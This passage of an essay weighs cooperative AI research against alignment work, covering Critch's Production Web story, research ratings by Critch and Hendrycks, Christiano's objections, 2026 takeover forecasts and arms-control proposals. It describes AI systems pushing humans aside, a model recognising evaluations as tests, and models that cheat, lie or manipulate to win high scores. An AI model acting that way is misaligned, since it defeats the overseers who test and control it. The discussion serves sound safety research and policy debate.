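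Goods become plentiful and very cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow for them, and regulators lose the records they would need to follow the companies' activity. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts are little help, because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, and consumers seem to be doing well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the factories for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

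Critch retells the story with variations in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or countries loosen their rules to attract the new companies. The ending stays the same, because competition rewards whoever automates next. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues regardless of who carries out each step. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not stop it. Critch therefore wants less competitive pressure as well as AI systems that strongly prefer not to push people aside.

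In another of Critch's stories, closer to arms control, two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons, and each promises to annihilate the other if attacked. One system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone, whether machines retaliate automatically or human officers do so under orders. Better sensors would make such a war less likely, but he points out that deterring threats with threats is also a cause.

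### Why multi-agent learning scored two out of ten

Critch scored ten research areas in his 2020 post and gave multi-agent reinforcement learning low scores, even though his argument might seem to favour it. It was the main method in Dafoe and colleagues' field at the time. The table shows five of the areas, with scores out of ten that he calls entirely subjective.

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
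|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Critch expected companies to use multi-agent learning mostly to run fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger people. Research on cooperation between separately trained agents could prevent destructive conflicts between such fleets, but it could also help machines cooperate or collude in ways that exclude people, who might gradually lose influence. He gave the field a much higher score for educational value because it shows researchers how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well.

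He preferred computational social choice, which studies algorithms for turning many people's preferences into a group decision. He argued that computer scientists can help future regulators by solving problems before anyone has made the solutions compulsory. Companies can plausibly say that a requirement is impossible to meet if researchers are ten years away from the necessary technique, but that excuse is much weaker once the technique exists.

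Preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, came last partly because advertisers and product designers already pay for it. Critch also thought that progress on alignment would bring powerful AI into use sooner and leave less time to agree on treaties about it. His case for cooperation therefore gives little support to much of the technical work that Dafoe and colleagues proposed.

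### Christiano's objections

Christiano replied in the comments under both posts. He agreed that the world would be safer if people could reach mutually beneficial deals more often, and that the ability to coordinate matters in almost any extinction scenario. But he thought cooperation was never the problem in itself, because every scenario of failure involves some other problem that people would like to solve together. He therefore thought improving cooperation should be compared with working on that problem directly.

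Christiano thought the other problem in the Production Web was alignment. The companies' nominal owners end up with no profits and no control, which is not what they wanted from their AI. Companies in the story accept poorly aligned systems because those systems are more capable. If alignment research made well-aligned systems nearly as capable, fewer companies would have to choose between alignment and capability. He thought that good alignment between single people and single AI systems would basically resolve the problems in the stories.

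He also expected coordination among reasonably well-aligned AI systems to be much like coordination among people. If so, improving existing institutions and studying real coordination problems in detail would generally be worth more than multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. In his comments on the 2020 post, he called improving institutions directly one of the best ways to make the world better, but said that this would mostly not look like AI research and that computer scientists were probably not the best people to do it.

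Critch replied that he did not think cooperation was the whole problem either. He thought the danger was that people would fail to cooperate on alignment, and that avoiding this would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. He accepted Christiano's point that better cooperation is one of several ways to help people confront their problems, and that, like the others, it may also bring new problems sooner. But he still thought that AI raises distinctive coordination problems and that Christiano underrated technical work on human institutions. He did not expect smart contracts, blockchain programs that carry out agreements automatically, to save the world, but he cited them as an example of how a technical idea can change the way people cooperate.

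By the end, Critch and Christiano agreed on many points. Neither believed that alignment or cooperation alone would be enough, and both valued better institutions. Critch said he was not asking Christiano to stop working on alignment, but they still disagreed about what an additional technical researcher should do.

### Does alignment make AI safer or only earlier?

Part of this disagreement was about how companies decide when to release a product. Critch thought reliability was the dominant factor. If a company releases an AI system as soon as its reliability reaches 90 on some scale, research that improves reliability brings the release forward, but the system still scores 90. Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together. For example, a company might release a system once its reliability and speed add up to 150, which without the research would happen at 80 for reliability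 and 70 for speed. If the research adds ten points to reliability, the company might release a little earlier, with reliability at 85 and speed at 65. The system would then be more reliable at release than the 80 it would have scored without the research.

They left the question open, partly because confidentiality agreements hide much of what companies do. More evidence has since appeared in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), which reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers later told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, partly because the model recognised about half of the tests as tests. OpenAI released it anyway. This fits Christiano's account better than it fits a fixed threshold, since the company evidently weighed safety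 against other things. But it also supports Critch's broader worry that competition determines how much safety is enough. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections.

### What would alignment leave unsolved?

Christiano's argument is strongest on the Production Web, because owners who could still direct their companies would not knowingly let them use up the oxygen. But alignment would not solve every version of the story. If the damage from each company fell on all the companies' owners, well-aligned advisers might still tell each owner not to pay to prevent it, for the same reason that players free-ride in the public goods game.

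Unlike the people in the Production Web, the owners in this example still control their companies, so they can vote for a law that makes everyone pay and use AI to help write it. Alignment would leave humanity with roughly the cooperation problems it already has, plus more powerful tools for both sides of every dispute. Climate negotiations suggest that such problems can last for decades, but humanity could recover from them more easily than from a permanent loss of control.

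Christiano's argument is weaker for the war between two countries. Their governments chose to threaten annihilation, and a system that faithfully carries out that threat is aligned with the government that built it. More reliable machines would reduce false alarms but not remove the danger. Scale also makes it hard to count on perfect reliability. Critch calculates that if something happens a million times, each instance must be at least 99.99994% safe to give even a 55% chance that none ends in disaster. Institutions that can contain a failure are therefore useful even when alignment usually works.

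### Three routes and a set of ratings

Rohin Shah, writing about the 2021 *Nature* commentary, described three ways in which research on cooperation could reduce existential risk:

- AI systems that cooperate well with any kind of agent should be less likely to fall into conflicts, failed bargains or commitment races.
- AI systems that are good at cooperating with people in particular should be easier to align with their principals and should deal better with everyone else.
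- AI systems that help others cooperate could reduce dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

Shah felt best about helping others cooperate because it leaves the most room for improvement, and he saw the other two routes as almost special cases of it. Research on cooperation with people could also serve alignment, so the two don't fully compete. Shah nevertheless guessed at about the same time that, other things being equal, an additional technical researcher would do more good on alignment. He thought this mattered less than which subject the researcher found more interesting.

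He also doubted that multi-agent reinforcement learning was the best way to produce cooperative AI. He suggested it might be better to train a large language model first and then use human judgments to make it cooperative. Companies have since built their chatbots roughly this way, and most of the recent experiments on cooperation use such models. The results have been mixed. In the climate game, for example, several models paid a fair share even when paying helped nobody.

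In their *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues rated cooperative AI and other safety problems from one to three dots. Some of their ratings appear below.

| Research area | Importance | Neglect | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| AI that avoids seeking power | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Resistance to adversarial attacks | 3 | 1 | 2 |
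| AI for cyber defence | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Hendrycks and colleagues gave cooperative AI one dot for tractability because meaningful research on several agents making long sequences of decisions was especially difficult at the time. A reader challenged its high rating for neglect because Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone. The rating and the paper count can both be right, since few of those papers were about existential risk.

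The ratings now look dated in both respects. Researchers can run thousands of games between language models at modest cost, and the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners have offered millions of dollars for work on interacting agents. Experiments have become easier, but using their results to change a treaty is still hard. The ratings also do not establish which area should take priority, because Hendrycks and colleagues say they are proposing a varied portfolio, not arguing for one area above the rest.

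### Do short forecasts favour alignment?

Christiano has since become much more worried about the near future. On 9 November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) describes a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with a president as powerless to stop them as one person facing the American military. He puts the chance at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He expects them to be more careful than that, but still considers the risk exceptionally high.

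These numbers are personal judgments, as Christiano says himself, and his have varied. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He became more alarmed partly because of October's progress in mathematics, which he thinks exceeded the previous decade's. Machine learning research resembles mathematics and could speed up in the same way, though it is messier and needs more computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, agrees that the danger is real but thinks many people have revised their forecasts too far. He advises preparing both for upheaval in 2027 and for a fairly normal 2029.

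Slow research is worth less if highly capable AI is likely to arrive soon. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a conversation in which Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. A research programme that needs until 2029 to produce anything useful, and is worthless if such AI arrives first, would keep about 80% of its value on Erdil's forecast and less than half on Kokotajlo's. Such forecasts greatly weaken the case for Critch's plan to prepare for the demands of regulators 10 to 30 years ahead, and for any hope that AI researchers will gradually develop general cooperative skill and later apply it to world politics.

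The takeover that Christiano fears would be a failure of alignment, which seems to favour alignment research. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, sometimes by cheating, lying or manipulating people. A climate treaty would not change that. But many alignment projects are also slow or uncertain. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts his own organisation's chance of success closer to 10% than 50% (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*).

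If alignment research is unlikely to finish in time, an agreement that provides more time becomes much more valuable, though it would achieve little if nobody used that time to make AI safer. As an invented example, suppose alignment has a 30% chance of succeeding at the present pace and a 50% chance if governments and companies agree to slow down for two years. Suppose hiring more alignment researchers would raise each figure by a tenth, to 33% and 55%. The extra researchers then add 3 percentage points without the agreement and 5 with it, while the agreement adds 20 points without the extra researchers and 22 with them. Each kind of work can therefore make the other more valuable.

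Christiano now recommends both alignment and cooperation work. He thinks that AI companies should probably slow down, and his third lecture covered transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. This is consistent with his 2021 writing, in which he already valued better institutions, but it brings him close to Critch's view that the danger lies in failing to cooperate on alignment.

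### Can anyone agree to slow down?

A slowdown is a social dilemma for AI companies, as in the race models described earlier. Rodriguez points out that a company that holds back gives its rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough, including the heads of AI companies and the leaders of a couple of countries. Agreement is easier in a small group, but the three governments that need to agree on nuclear limits have not done so.

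The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), so a deal between them would cover most of the industry. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies to pace their progress. Washington and Beijing both rejected the idea, and the Chinese state newspaper China Daily called it a bid for profit. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium, argues in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the dangers seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem. The two governments planned to begin a dialogue on AI safety in November. Kokotajlo and Erdil have different forecasts but agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global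 treaty may be necessary.

Poor security could undermine even a successful agreement. In Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano worries that if a company built a very powerful system and delayed its release, someone might steal the system or the methods behind it. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them. This makes ordinary computer security some of the most urgent work, though it is neither cooperation research nor alignment research.

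Forecasts of an early AI takeover strengthen the case for agreements about AI much more than the case for cooperation research in general. Climate change will do most of its damage over decades, so AI tools for climate treaties would do little to prevent a takeover within three years. Nuclear arms control is more relevant because it involves some of the same governments and similar problems of inspection. But Christiano's September estimate still left an 85% chance of no such loss of control within three years. That is a good reason not to abandon slower work on climate or institutions, but a weaker reason to fund it from an AI safety budget.

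### Should AI researchers lead on arms control?

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026), Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government research centre, argue that diplomats lack the technical tools for treaties on military AI and need AI researchers' help. INF Treaty inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement can show that an AI system will not escalate a crisis. If two countries signed a treaty today and then relied on AI advisers, neither could check how the other's adviser would behave.

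Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to work out which parts of a military AI system rivals could safely inspect, such as its code, training data or logs. They also propose testing whether the computing power behind a military system predicts how dangerous it is. They reason that a limit on computing power would be easier to verify than a limit on abilities, but would be useful only if computing power and abilities are closely related. Other proposals include simulated negotiations between adversaries and ways to detect when officers are gradually losing control to machines.

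To show why human control matters, Fujimoto and Benz recall Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computer reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. Procedure required him to report an attack, but he correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had set off the satellite warning. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI system could allow for that kind of disobedience, and suggest that each country may be safer if it insists that its rivals keep people in charge.

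Fujimoto and Benz also give reasons why their proposal might fail. Inspections can expose weaknesses, and some scholars think that arms control is futile or even makes war more likely. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of talks, partly because the same research has civilian and military uses and many private companies and laboratories do it. AI is probably harder to inspect. They reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, which is true but does not make a treaty more achievable. They concede that it may be too early for formal limits and see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without imposing limits.

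Others would have officials lead. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which Bill of the newsletter Sinocism drafted in September with the help of OpenAI's Astra, proposes quarterly meetings on dangers such as nuclear accidents, engineered diseases and uncontrolled AI. The American treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier would lead the meetings, preferably in Switzerland, and the White House science office would coordinate much of the technical work. The work was divided similarly for the INF Treaty, for which specialists built the instruments and political leaders decided what to accept.

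The two views are closer than they seem, because Fujimoto and Benz mostly want AI researchers to lead the technical research. Much of that research remains to be done. In ChinaTalk's *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, Nathan Lambert objects to the proposal to pace the frontier on the grounds that nobody can measure where it is. AI researchers could also help by telling negotiators what an inspection would prove and what it would reveal, but they have no special authority on the political terms. A freeze at current levels would leave China with about a fifth of America's computing capacity, and only governments can decide whether that is acceptable.
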